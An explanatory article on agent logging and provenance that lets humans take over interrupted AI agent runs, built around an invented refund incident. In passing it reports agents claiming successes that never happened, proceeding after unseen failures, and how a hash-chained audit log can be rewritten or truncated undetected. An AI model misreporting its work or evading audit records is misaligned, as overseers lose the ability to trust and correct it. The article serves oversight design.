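# How AI agents can leave records that let people take over mid-incident

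## What a person taking over from an agent has to find out

An AI agent is an AI model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools that read or change real systems, such as tools to search files, edit code, send messages or move money. Many runs finish without help, but some stop partway because a service fails, the agent reaches a spending limit, or somebody sees something alarming and stops it. A person then has to finish the work or undo it. That person usually did not watch the run, so what they can learn depends on the records left by the agent and the software around it.

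### How a run unfolds

A model by itself only produces text. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, defines an agent as a model plus a harness, which is everything except the model. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) finds no single definition of the term. In *What makes a harness a harness*, Macedo (2026) proposes that a harness must run a loop of reasoning, action and observation, give the model an interface to tools, manage what text the model sees, and contain at least one control that does not depend on the model obeying it. Macedo requires this control because an agent that hits an obstacle sometimes reports a success that never happened.

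The harness runs each tool call, which is a single action such as running a command, editing a file or sending a request. This matters in a takeover because the harness can record every call without relying on the model.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt, and the model returns either a final message, which ends the cycle, or a request for a tool call. If the model requests a call, the harness runs it, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again.

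Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives an example in its developer documentation. A user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in one file. On its first turn, the agent runs the tests and gets three failures. On its second, it reads two files. On its third, it edits one of them and reruns the tests, which pass. On its fourth, it only writes a sentence reporting that the bug is fixed.

The agent wrote that closing sentence only because the loop reached its end. An operator can cap the number of turns, and a run that hits the cap ends with an error code and no final response. With a cap of two turns, the run above would have stopped before the edit. Even when a coding agent does write a complete closing message, its main output is often the changes it makes on the user's machine, as Bolin points out.

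In a long run, the history can also outgrow the amount of text a model can take in at once. The harness then compacts it, replacing older messages with something shorter. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in a run may be lost this way, so an instruction can still apply after it has dropped out of the text the model sees. In OpenAI's version, the replacement includes an encrypted item that carries the model's understanding of the earlier conversation, and a person cannot read that item.

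### An interrupted run of refunds

In an invented case, a billing error has left a company owing refunds to 400 customers, and an agent is issuing them one at a time. The agent has also paused the nightly invoice job, the scheduled program that bills customers. At refund 137, the payment service does not reply in time, and the run stops.

That leaves 263 refunds not yet started. Twelve of these are large enough to need the finance department's approval. The company calls in a responder, whose job is to bring the incident under control.

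A timeout shows only that the harness stopped waiting for an answer, not that the payment service refused the request. The service may have paid customer 137 or lost the request, or it may still be processing the payment.

### Three kinds of takeover

A takeover happens when a person or another agent takes control of unfinished work and becomes responsible for continuing it. How much time this successor has depends on how the takeover came about.

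In a planned handoff, the agent or a program watching it chooses when to hand over and prepares for it. *Agentic Metacognition* (Xu, 2025) describes a design in which a second, smaller agent monitors the first and brings in a person when the first keeps repeating the same call, when a step takes unusually long, or when the task needs judgement the first agent lacks. The person receives the original request, the full conversation log, any partial results and the state of the task at the moment of failure, plus a summary of what the agent was attempting and which trigger ended the run.

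The list is sensible, but Xu's experiment does little to test it. The success rate rose from 75.78% without the monitor to 83.56% with it, but only 3 of the 517 monitored runs involved a handoff, and one of those counted as a success, so handoffs cannot account for the 39 fewer failures. By the paper's timings, all 517 runs together took less than a tenth of a second, so nobody read a summary during a run.

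A forced takeover allows no such preparation. In *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined 22 agent systems and distinguished interruption, which pauses or stops the agent, from takeover, in which the user assumes control of the agent's environment. They identify a difficulty with actions that are in progress or have only just finished, such as refund 137. The system might abort at once or complete the current step, and someone has to design a safe way to roll back afterwards. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of failures between people and agents, includes the broader problem that control may return to the user only after consequential actions have begun or finished.

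Time pressure also changes what counts as a good enough reason to act. In *Dear researchers*, Hochstein (2026), a reliability engineer, writes that someone debugging wants the cause and a permanent fix, whereas an incident responder wants the system healthy as soon as possible and will undo a recent change merely because it coincided with the trouble. Hochstein cites an outage at the social network Bluesky in April 2026, when an engineer restored service before finding the root cause, using a workaround he described as "insane but did the job".

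This habit works well when recent changes are easy to reverse. It is riskier with an agent's side effects, which are changes the agent makes beyond the output someone asked for. In the refund case, the pause in the invoice job is a conspicuous recent change, so a person taking over might restart the job as an obvious repair. If the agent paused the job because it still contained the billing error, restarting it would send out another night of wrong invoices.

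Pressure also limits how much a responder can read. Hochstein describes newcomers to an incident who face a large number of chat messages, or open a shared document and cannot tell which parts are out of date. In his account, AI diagnosis tools do not remove the problem because they add another signal that responders do not know how far to trust. A responder first needs a short statement of the current situation, with times attached, and can read the full history later if it is still available.

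Someone investigating an incident afterwards, unlike someone taking over during it, has days or weeks and wants everything. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) ask for activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and details of each tool, including its state before, during and after the agent used it. Investigators also need the exact model version and settings to re-run an incident.

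The records a person needs to take over may already have been deleted. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it detected violations of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI let approved customers opt for no retention. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for an initial period by default, and for longer where agents do riskier work such as making purchases.

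The responder can also destroy evidence. *Managing Incidents*, a chapter from Google's guide to running reliable services, lists three priorities in order: stopping the harm, restoring service and preserving the evidence. That order makes sense while customers are losing money, but each repair overwrites some of the evidence. Once the responder restarts the invoice job, only records made beforehand will show how the agent left it.

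### The responder's questions

Airline pilots faced a version of this problem decades ago, when automated flight controls first entered cockpits. In *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, Barshi, Degani and colleagues recall Earl Wiener's observation that pilots wanted to know what the automation was doing and why, how they had got into the present situation, and what the automation would do next.

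The crash of Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 shows how a handover can leave out the essential fact. A faulty sensor was causing an automatic system, MCAS, to push the aircraft's nose down, and the captain corrected the trim after each push. After 21 activations he asked the first officer to take control and did not mention the corrections. The aircraft was properly trimmed at that moment. MCAS then activated again, the first officer did not compensate enough, and the aircraft dived into the sea. Other factors also contributed, including a stall warning that had been shaking the captain's controls throughout the flight and the crew not knowing that MCAS existed. But an accurate description of the aircraft's condition at the handover would have sounded reassuring while omitting the corrections that were keeping it in that condition.

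An agent that has stopped will take no further steps of its own, so the responder's questions differ a little from the pilots':

- What was the goal? The responder needs the original request with its limits, since a later summary may have lost some of them. Here the goal is to refund each of 400 customers once.
- What did the agent do? Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, built test tasks around this question. In one, an agent has already updated the address on an order, and its successor has to recognise that and also avoid doing it again. With refunds, a repeat costs money.
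- What else changed? The invoice job is one known side effect. Stopping an agent does not reverse such changes, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns the job of reverting them, where necessary, to whoever controls the environment the agent ran in.
- What is still running? *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) calls for reliable tracking of every sub-process that an agent may have started or delegated to others. Delegated work is easy to miss. In Anthropic's harness a subagent returns only its final response to the main agent, so its individual steps do not appear in the main agent's context.
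- What is uncertain? Refund 137, at least. The responder also has to learn whether anything else ended without a clear result.
- What must nobody do yet? The missing finance approval is a blocker, an unresolved condition that forbids an action until someone meets it. Blockers are fragile: *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) studies how a firm stop can turn into a mere caveat as one agent summarises its work for the next.

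Correct answers can still lead to a mistake if others are missing. A responder who learns that 263 refunds remain, but doesn't learn about the blocker, may issue twelve payments that finance has not approved.

### Who writes the records

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) studies 5,851 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents. It distinguishes the plan an agent states, the log of its tool calls, and its final report. The agent writes the plan and the report, but the harness records the log as the calls happen, so a responder can check the other two against it. A responder may also find recorded reasoning (the text a model writes while working out what to do) or a handoff note (a short document for whoever continues the work). The log, the agent's messages and any recorded reasoning together make up the trace of a run.

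| Record | Who writes it | When | After the stop at refund 137 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated plan | The agent | Before and during the work | May exist, may be out of date |
| Log | The harness and the systems the agent acts on | As each call runs | Should run up to the timeout |
| Recorded reasoning | The agent, though the model's provider may release only a summary | Between calls | Partial at best |
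| Report | The agent | At the end of the run | Missing, because the run never reached its end |
| Handoff note | The agent, another model or a person | During the run or at the handoff | Exists only if someone arranged for it |

Even the plan may be recorded in more than one place. Some harnesses give the model a planning tool that keeps a task list, and agents also describe their next steps in ordinary prose. In sessions that contained both, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the two agreed little, with an average score of 0.275 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Agents typically wrote the task list early, in the terms of the user's request, and the prose plan later, after reading the code.

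Recorded reasoning might explain why the invoice job was paused, but it is often missing. Only 11.5% of the same sessions contained any, with a median length of 40 characters. Codex, the OpenAI agent that Bolin describes, receives its model's reasoning as a readable summary alongside an encrypted block. A responder can't rely on waiting for the report either, because reports leave out most of what agents do.

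The Singapore Consensus distinguishes auditability (whether people can reconstruct an agent's actions) from legibility (whether they can understand them). A complete log of several hundred calls may satisfy an auditor but be of little use to someone who has ten minutes to read it before taking over.

Handoff notes are meant to close that gap, and the agent that did the work doesn't have to write them. *Handoff Debt* (2026) compares successors that receive only the files, the raw trace, a prose summary, or a note with fixed fields. In the tests by Li and colleagues, a separate model, GPT-4.1, prepared the structured notes from the recorded history. Notes can still be written this way after an agent has stopped, as long as the history survives.

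The refund agent left no note, so its responder has only a log, which ends at a payment request with no reply, and perhaps an old plan. The invoice job is due to run tonight, and 263 customers are still waiting. Sending refund 137 again could pay the customer twice, but skipping it could leave them unpaid.

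## What a log must hold for the state to be rebuilt

The refund log ends with a request that has no reply, and that request is there only because the harness logged it before sending it. If the harness logged calls only when they finished, the log would contain 136 refunds and a paused job, with no trace of customer 137. A responder would reasonably resume at customer 137 and might pay that customer twice.

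Database engineers have worked for decades on how to rebuild state from a log, because a computer can lose power halfway through any change. Their methods show most of what an agent's log needs to contain, though some of those methods don't work when the changes happen in another company's systems.

### Logging a change before making it

Moving money between two accounts in one database means changing two balances. If the machine stops between the two changes, the money has left one account without reaching the other. Databases therefore group such changes into a transaction, which must take effect completely or not at all.

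*ARIES* (Mohan, Haderle and colleagues, 1992) describes a recovery method that IBM built into DB2 and several other systems. It relies on write-ahead logging, which requires the database to save a log entry for each change in storage that survives a crash before it overwrites the old data on disk. The entry contains what the database needs to undo or redo the change, such as the values before and after. A transaction counts as complete only when the log also holds an entry that commits it.

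After a crash, the database first reads the log to find the transactions that were in progress, a step that the unsigned explainer *ARIES, how every database recovers* calls analysis. It then redoes every logged change missing from the disk, and finally rolls back the transactions that never committed. It logs the rollback too and never undoes those entries, so a second crash during recovery does no extra harm. People repairing an agent's work also need to log their repairs. For example, a responder who restarts the invoice job and then goes off shift should leave an entry for the restart.

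ARIES also requires each page of data to store the number of the latest log entry applied to it. The database compares that number with the log to tell whether a change reached the page. A payment company's records don't include entry numbers from a client's agent log, so refund 137 is harder to resolve than a database crash.

### Events, checkpoints and sagas

In event sourcing, a program stores every change as an event and computes the current state from the events. *Event Sourcing*, on the software designer Martin Fowler's website, describes starting from a blank state and rerunning the events up to any chosen moment, so a responder could see the state of the refund run at refund 90. Rerunning every event takes time, so programs also save snapshots of the state. *Pattern*, an online guide, describes a program that loads the latest snapshot and applies only the events since.

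Microsoft's *Reference 3* recommends events that express business intent, such as Alice booking seat E23, over events that only give a field's new value. A responder who reads only that the invoice job's "enabled" setting became "false" may set it back, but one who reads that the agent paused the job because it still contained the billing error would leave it paused.

Neither method helps much with undoing 136 payments. A database can roll back a transaction because nobody else has relied on its changes yet, but each refund is effectively final once the payment service makes it. In *SAGAS*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) addressed a related problem, long transactions that delayed other people's. They proposed splitting each one into a sequence of shorter transactions, called a saga. The system guarantees that either all the short transactions complete or compensating transactions amend the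 part that ran.

A compensating action is a new action, such as charging a customer to recover a mistaken refund, and it can fail like any other. It also requires an accurate record of what happened, because charging customer 137 to reverse a refund that never arrived would be a second error.

Some agent systems already work this way. According to *POLAR* (2026), SagaLLM writes the compensating actions when it plans the work and runs them in reverse order after a failure, and STRATUS keeps a stack of executed actions for a separate undo agent.

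### Two entries for every action

Together, these methods require the harness to record an intention before every tool call that changes something, and the result afterwards. The intention contains the exact request, its purpose, and the current value of whatever the call will change.

Several recent agent designs follow the rule of logging before acting. In *LogAct* (2026), Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues at Meta built a harness that cannot run an action until the intention is in a durable log and separate checking programs have voted to approve it. The harness in *L3M* (2026) stores its records before anything they authorise leaves the process. *SAFEFLOW* (2025) writes an entry before each operation that describes the operation's purpose and marks it as incomplete.

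Pairing the entries gives each action one of four statuses:

- **Intended:** the log holds the intention, and the call is still in progress.
- **Confirmed:** the service has replied that the change happened.
- **Failed:** evidence shows that the call ended without effect and cannot take effect later.
- **Unknown:** everything else, including a timeout, or an intention with no result after the run has stopped.

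An error message alone is not enough reason to log an action as "failed". In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026), a researcher at Microsoft, tested agents on simulated services that sometimes carried out a request and then returned a server error. Six leading models repeated the action in 8% of those cases. A harness that logs "failed" after every error would lead the person taking over to make the same mistake.

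The log must also hold the service's replies, because the agent's beliefs about what happened can be wrong. Jack Vanlightly's essay *Remediation* (2025) discusses an agent that failed to create a folder, carried on as if it existed, and lost a user's files. Vanlightly doubts that such an agent should attempt the repair, and asks whether the logs would hold enough for a person to do it.

The size of each logged action also matters, because a single entry for a large batch doesn't show how much of the batch was finished. Balakrishnan and colleagues killed an agent that was working far too slowly through 2,000 folders, computing a checksum (a short code for verifying contents) for each. A second agent read the first one's logged intentions, found the slow code, and finished the remaining 816 folders in 0.36 seconds. It had to count lines in the output file to learn that 1,184 were already done.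 An intention in this system can be a whole block of code, and the second agent's log has only one for all 816 folders. Repeating a checksum only wastes time, but repeating a refund pays a customer twice. If a refund agent ran one script for 400 customers, its log would hold one intention for all of them, and the responder would have to get the count from the payment service.

### Why a timeout settles nothing

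The harness gets no reply whether the payment service lost the request for refund 137, paid it or is still processing it. If the harness looks up the payment and resends the request when it finds none, it can still pay twice, because the first request may be in progress. Li tested this approach in 25,930 runs with nine models. When only the reply had been lost, the leading models almost always checked first, and they duplicated the action in 0.5% of cases. They duplicated it in 56% of cases when the request was still in progress, because they checked, found nothing and sent a second request before the first went through.

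Li also proves that no amount of checking can remove this risk. A procedure that finds no payment must eventually resend the request, because otherwise the customer would get nothing if the original was lost. Suppose the procedure waits at most T before resending, and a completed payment takes λ to show up in a lookup. If the original request takes effect later than T + λ, every lookup before the resend gives the same answer as if the request had been lost. The procedure therefore resends, and the customer is paid twice. Waiting solves the problem only if the service guarantees a maximum processing time, and Li notes that few do.

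An idempotency key, a unique label that the client attaches to a request, avoids this problem. If the service receives the same key again, it returns the original outcome without acting again. The key works roughly like the entry numbers in ARIES, because it lets someone match a record in one system to an effect in another. When Li made every simulated service support keys, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 late requests that agents sent again with the original key produced a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first attempt without a key or changed the key on the retry.

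A careful local log does not replace the key. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open models on 12 tasks in which the reply to a successful action went missing. Blind retrying duplicated the action in 53.33% of trials. Adding a local log of the calls, without a way to query the service, reduced this only to 51.67%. Keys helped less than in Li's tests because only three of the 12 services recognised them. There were no duplicates on those three, but the rate across all 12 was still 45.42%.

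### The refund log, entry by entry

Here is the refund run as a harness following the rule would have recorded it.

| Entry | Content | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Task: refund each of the 400 listed customers once. Twelve listed refunds need finance approval | |
| 2 | Intention: pause the nightly invoice job, now enabled, because it still contains the billing error | Intended |
| 3 | Result: job paused | Confirmed |
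| 4 | Intention: refund customer 1, with amount and key | Intended |
| 5 | Result: paid, with the service's reference number | Confirmed |
| 6–275 | The same two entries for each of customers 2 to 136 | Confirmed |
| 276 | Intention: refund customer 137, with amount and key | Intended |
| 277 | No reply within the time limit | Unknown |

The 263 refunds not yet started have no entries of their own. The responder gets that number by subtracting the 137 customers with intentions from the 400 listed in entry 1, so the log must include the original list. If the harness itself had crashed, entry 277 would be missing too, and the lone intention in entry 276 would still mark refund 137 as unknown.

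A log that recorded only results would contain entries 3 and 5 and the 135 later confirmations. The responder could correctly conclude from these that 136 customers have their money. But even if someone supplied the list of 400, the responder couldn't tell customer 137 apart from the other 263 customers without a confirmation. The responder would also learn that the invoice job is paused, but not why or what its setting was before.

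With the full log, the responder knows which refund to investigate and can ask the payment service about it by key or amount. If the service reports the payment as made, the matter is closed. If it finds nothing, the responder has to decide whether to send the request again. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, accept two grounds for doing so. Either authoritative evidence shows that the first attempt ended without effect and cannot take effect later, or the provider guarantees that a repeat with the same key will not create another effect. Applied to customer 137, their analysis comes out like this:

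| Responder's choice | Request never took effect | Request still in progress | Paid, but not yet visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resend with the original key | Paid once | Paid once | Paid once |
| Resend with a new key | Paid once | Paid twice | Paid twice |
| Do not resend | Unpaid | Paid once | Paid once |

Resending with the original key is safe in every column, but only while the server still keeps that key. *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files* (2026), a study of payment software, notes that under the draft internet standard for these keys, each server chooses how long to keep them, and clients should not assume a key lasts longer than that. Liu and colleagues assume 24 hours. If a responder resends refund 137 two days later, the service may treat it as a new payment, so the intention should also record when the harness first sent the request and when the key expires.

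If the successor is another agent, the key also needs a clear label. Liu and colleagues showed GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, the valid key and an invalid one. Luna used the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt described the invalid one as an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt called it a "Candidate recovery key". Two sibling models, Sol and Terra, used the valid key in all 40 decisions under each description.

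If the payment service does not support keys, the responder can wait out any guaranteed processing time and check again, or ask the provider's staff. Meanwhile, of the 263 refunds not yet started, 251 need no approval and can go ahead, since none depends on customer 137. The responder records whatever they learn about refund 137 in a new entry and leaves entry 277 unchanged.

That leaves the invoice job. Entry 2 records its earlier setting, so the responder could easily restore it. But the entry also gives the reason for the pause, a billing error, so the responder will leave the job paused tonight unless somebody has fixed the error.

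### Which side effects can be reversed

*Revisable by Design* (2026) defines three kinds of side effect. A reversible one has an exact inverse. A compensable one has no exact inverse, but a further action can leave things in an acceptable state. An irreversible one has no compensating action, or only ones with unacceptable drawbacks.

Pausing the invoice job is reversible. A mistaken refund is at best compensable, since the company can ask for the money back, and *Task-State Governance* (2026) classifies completed financial settlements as irreversible. An email is also hard to classify. The company can send a correction, but as Vanlightly notes, it can't undo the fact that the wrong person has read the email.

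The kind of tool is a poor guide to whether its effects can be undone, which depends heavily on circumstances. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for exact restoration: someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever undoes the change must have the authority to write that state back, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. A log can meet the first requirement but not the other two.

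Even where all three hold, writing back the old state can destroy other people's work. In experiments with text files, Waghmare and Sufi had a second writer add to a file after the agent's edit. Restoring the saved copy erased the addition. Merging the two versions preserved additions made in separate paragraphs and left overlapping edits for someone to resolve. The invoice job carries the same risk if a colleague has changed its schedule since the agent paused it. Before restoring anything, the responder should check that the current setting is still the one the agent left.

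### What a replay cannot bring back

Vendors sometimes promise more than event logs can deliver. Akka sells an event-log system, and its guide *How do you reconstruct what an agent knew when it decided?* describes the reconstruction as exact. That is plausible for the agent's recorded state. If the harness stored every message and tool result in order, a responder can recover the text the model was given at refund 90.

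When the model is run again from that point, small rounding differences in the hardware can change the words it produces, even at settings meant to make its output repeatable, as Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *ACRFence*. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) therefore proposes logging every model output and tool response and feeding these back in during a replay, up to the point of failure.

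The same precaution applies to calls to outside services. *General Versioning Concerns*, a chapter on event sourcing, gives the example of charging somebody's credit card and then replaying the event. A safe replay reuses the recorded reply and sends nothing. In the refund run, that works for 136 payments, but entry 276 has no reply to reuse, so the responder can't learn anything new about customer 137 from the replay.

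Restoring an agent from a checkpoint and letting it continue is riskier still. Zheng and colleagues had an agent transfer money through a simulated bank, crashed it after the transfer, and restored it to a checkpoint from just before. The restored agent made the transfer again with a new reference number, so the bank's duplicate check did not recognise it. This happened in all 10 trials with a restore and none of the 10 without one. The test was small and used one model, Qwen3-32B, but the cause is general, because restoring a checkpoint removes the reference number from the agent's state without reversing the payment. Zheng and colleagues found reports of related problems in 12 agent frameworks. In two further trials, a restored agent reused a single-use approval because the service checked only that the approval was genuine.

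As a remedy, Zheng and colleagues propose logging irreversible effects outside the state that the checkpoint restores. If the restored agent requests a payment again, a program at the boundary returns the recorded reply without paying twice. They have not yet built this system, which would rely on another language model to judge whether two requests mean the same thing. A harness that keeps its idempotency keys outside the agent's restored memory would make much of that judgement unnecessary.

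### Whether good undo makes detailed logs unnecessary

An engineer might object that this logging is unnecessary if the agent works in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the real system, because a person taking over could throw the copy away and start again without reading anything.

When an agent has edited files in its own copy of a codebase and sent nothing out, discarding the copy may well be quicker than understanding it. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to agents that act on the outside world. The system makes local changes in a shadow copy and holds outgoing messages and requests in an outbox until it has checked the whole task. It stopped all 45 test workflows that would otherwise have broken a policy, and in separate tests it rolled back local changes in a median of 4.17 milliseconds.

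With an outbox, finance could have reviewed the whole list of refunds before any money moved, and the twelve large refunds would have had their approvals. But the company still owes 400 customers money, so the outbox must eventually release the payments, and the 137th can time out as it did before. Chen and colleagues accept that once an outside effect has left the outbox, their system can only support auditing or compensating it. Their recovery log distinguishes committed, aborted, pending and compensated effects, which are close to the statuses the refund responder needs.

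Sent messages are no easier to undo. If the agent had also emailed each customer about the refund, deleting the sent copies would not change what the customers had read. Waghmare and Sufi put deliberately sending content to outsiders in their least recoverable class, even when the sender can delete it. Of the 536 tools they list, 203 do more than read, and they put 115 of those in that class. The labels are drafts. One of the two reviewed 148 of them with AI suggestions and agreed with only 75. Where the reviewer disagreed, the new label nearly always rated the tool as harder to undo.

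Undo can also be insufficient when the agent's actions have had almost no effect outside the sandbox. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs, most of them attempts to answer research questions. Restoring the agent's state to just before the error would have been enough in 35. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. A language model annotated the runs, so the exact counts may be inaccurate. Choosing a restore point also requires a detailed record, because errors typically occurred about a fifth of the way through a run and became visible much later.

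Many agents currently have no way to undo their actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. Logging takes little storage. A 30-second programming task in LogAct produced about 80 kilobytes of log, 70 of which were fixed instructions that the harness gives the model at the start.

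## Provenance records and log formats

A log lists events in order, but a responder often starts from something that looks wrong and has to work backwards. In the refund case, that might be a settings file in which the invoice job is switched off. The responder wants to know which action changed the file, what the agent had read by then, and whose authority it was acting on. A person can find this by reading through 277 entries, but with a hundred thousand entries from several agents, they need links between entries, which provenance records supply.

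### Tracing a changed file

The most common vocabulary for provenance is PROV, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) explains PROV's three core classes. An entity is a piece of data, such as a file. An activity is a process that uses or produces data, such as a tool call. An agent is responsible for an activity, and in PROV it can be a person as well as a program.

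Suppose the refund agent paused the invoice job by editing its settings file after reading a report of the billing error, and that a billing manager had given it the task. The PROV record would contain five links:

- The new settings file *wasGeneratedBy* the edit call.
- The edit call *used* the old settings file.
- The edit call *used* the billing error report.
- The edit call *wasAssociatedWith* the refund agent.
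- The refund agent *actedOnBehalfOf* the billing manager.

The responder can follow the links from the new file to the edit call, and from there find an earlier version to restore, a likely reason for the change, and someone to phone. If the error report turns out to be wrong, the responder can also follow the links in the other direction to find every other action that used it.

The link to the manager records that the agent was working for her, but not that she approved the pause. For this reason, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, separate the graph of who passed authority to whom from the graph of where information came from and where it can flow. They want people to be able to trace every consequential action to a human, check that it stayed within what that human delegated, and contest it afterwards. In their review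 of 89 sources, few documented deployments reliably allowed all three.

The graph of information matters because agents act on text that outsiders can write. If the billing error report came in an email from a stranger, the responder has reason to doubt that the pause was justified, even though the agent was authorised to work on billing.

### What the model read, and whether it justified the action

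PROV-AGENT extends standard PROV, which has no specific place for the model's part in a decision. It treats each model query as an activity that uses a prompt and a particular model, with its settings, and generates a response. Each tool call links to the model queries that informed it. The responder could follow these links from the settings file, through the tool call that edited it, to the exact prompt and response behind the edit.

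Souza and colleagues demonstrated the design on a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Sensors collect data on each printed layer, a physics model simulates the options for the next one, and an agent running GPT-4o chooses among them. Each choice influences later ones, so an error can spread through the rest of the print. The links let a researcher trace a bad layer back to a prompt or list the later decisions it affected. The evaluation was preliminary, and the live connection between the sensors and the simulation was still under development.

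Even a complete chain of this kind shows only what influenced an action. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that a tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it, and that a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without providing any support for it. PROV's core relations cannot express this difference, so the survey adds relations between evidence and claims, such as support and contradiction.

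In the refund case, the pause depends on the claim that the invoice job still contains the billing error. Suppose an engineer posted a message that afternoon announcing a fix, but the agent never read it. A PROV graph would link the edit call to the error report and leave the message unconnected. A graph with evidence relations could mark the message as contradicting the claim. The responder needs to know about that contradiction to decide whether to restart the job tonight.

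Making that link takes judgement, though. A harness can observe that a call read a file, but not whether a message contradicts a claim, and a language model asked to judge that may be wrong. Wang and colleagues recommend recording how each part of a trace came about, and they use a weaker "candidate" link where content may have contributed to a claim but hasn't been shown to support it. Responders should treat candidate links as suggestions to check. None of the benchmarks in the survey's catalogue evaluates a complete provenance chain, so there is little evidence on how accurate such records would be in practice.

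### Two log formats

The quality of a provenance graph depends on the events it is built from, and software makers have not agreed on one format for those events. Two draft formats show their progress so far.

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that many companies use to monitor their software. Its basic unit is the span, which records one operation, its duration and the larger operation it belongs to. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* standardise names for operations, such as invoking an agent or executing a tool, and for details, such as the agent's version, the model and the type of any error. Harnesses record the instructions and chat history only if someone opts in. The monitoring company Honeycomb also documents fields for a tool call's arguments and result.

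In this format, refund 137 would appear as a tool call that ended with the error "timeout". If the harness itself had crashed during the call, there might be no span, because OpenTelemetry's software normally exports a span only after the operation ends. The responder would then have the results-only log, which omits customer 137.

The conventions also barely cover authority or plans. The agent's name and version identify the software that ran, but as the company TinyFish notes, an auditor also wants to know who authorised it and under what constraints. *Add semantic conventions for GenAI agent planning operation* (Krishnachaitanyakc, 2026) proposes a "plan" operation with no new fields. This would show when an agent planned and for how long, but it would not add a field for listing the 263 refunds still to do.

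The other format is a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) defines a record with 12 mandatory fields, including the agent's identity, the type of action, its outcome, and whether the harness wrote the record before, during or after the action. The March version lacked that last field, which Sharif added in August after developers who had built on the format pointed out that a log written entirely after the action could comply without giving any evidence that a check came first.

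The August version requires a record before any action that changes outside state or moves money, but only in systems that EU law classifies as high-risk. In a record written before an action, the outcome "success" means only that a check allowed the action to proceed, so a hurried responder who misses the phase field could conclude that customer 137 has been paid.

| | OpenTelemetry conventions | Agent Audit Trail, March | Agent Audit Trail, August |
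|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In development | Individual draft, since replaced | Individual draft, expires February 2027 |
| Intention before an action | No separate record | Possible, but not marked as such | Required for high-risk systems, mostly optional elsewhere |
| Side effects | Visible only as tool calls | Visible only as tool calls | Visible only as tool calls |
| Value before a change | No field | No field | No field |
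| Pending work | No field | No field | No field |
| Request sent to a tool | Has a field | Fingerprint only | Fingerprint only |

Neither format is settled. Greptime (2026), a database company, found changes to the generative AI conventions in every OpenTelemetry release from 1.37 to 1.41, including a new name for the field that identifies the model's provider. OpenTelemetry advises that existing software keep using the old names by default, so a responder who searches by the new name can miss older programs' records. The project moved the conventions to a separate repository in June 2026, and Wang (2026) reported in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the new repository had no official release as of August 21.

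The IETF proposal has even less standing. Anyone can submit an individual draft, and the IETF's page for the March version of the Sharif draft listed no IETF stream, the route a draft takes to publication.

A specification can define a field for a fact, but it can't show that harnesses will fill in the field correctly or that responders will find it in time. Even Sharif's own sample log has an error. It labels the record of a sanctions check as written before the check ran, but the record also gives the check's duration as 145 milliseconds, which nobody could have known until the check finished. None of the draft's validation rules would catch this.

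### How a hash chain works

Agent Audit Trail links its records in a hash chain, a common way to make later changes to a log detectable. Applied to the end of the refund log, it works like this:

1. The harness writes entry 276, the intention to refund customer 137, in a standard form, so that the same content always produces the same bytes.
2. It runs those bytes through SHA-256, a hash function that turns any data into a 64-character fingerprint. Changing one digit of the refund would produce a completely different fingerprint.
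3. It stores that fingerprint inside entry 277, which records the timeout.
4. When the responder adds entry 278, the software takes the fingerprint of the whole of entry 277, including the fingerprint stored there, and puts the result in entry 278.
5. To check the log later, a program recalculates each fingerprint from the first entry onwards and compares it with the one stored in the next entry.

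In Sharif's notation, with N as a record's position in the log,

prev_hash(N) = hex(SHA-256(JCS(record(N−1)))).

JCS is the method for putting the record into standard form, and "hex" means writing the fingerprint in digits and letters.

If someone changes the amount in entry 276, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in entry 277. They could replace the stored fingerprint too, but that changes entry 277, so they would then have to fix entry 278, and so on to the end of the log. Someone who can rewrite the whole file can do this, and the altered log will pass the check. To catch such a rewrite, the log's owner has to keep a recent fingerprint somewhere that person cannot reach.

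The newest entries are the least protected, and a responder needs them most. No later fingerprint covers the last entry, so someone could delete entries 276 and 277 from the stopped refund run and the remaining 275 would still form an unbroken chain. Sharif's format fingerprints the whole session when it closes, and Sharif recommends storing that fingerprint elsewhere, but a run that stops partway never closes normally. Copying the latest fingerprint to another system after every action that changes something would fix most of this problem.

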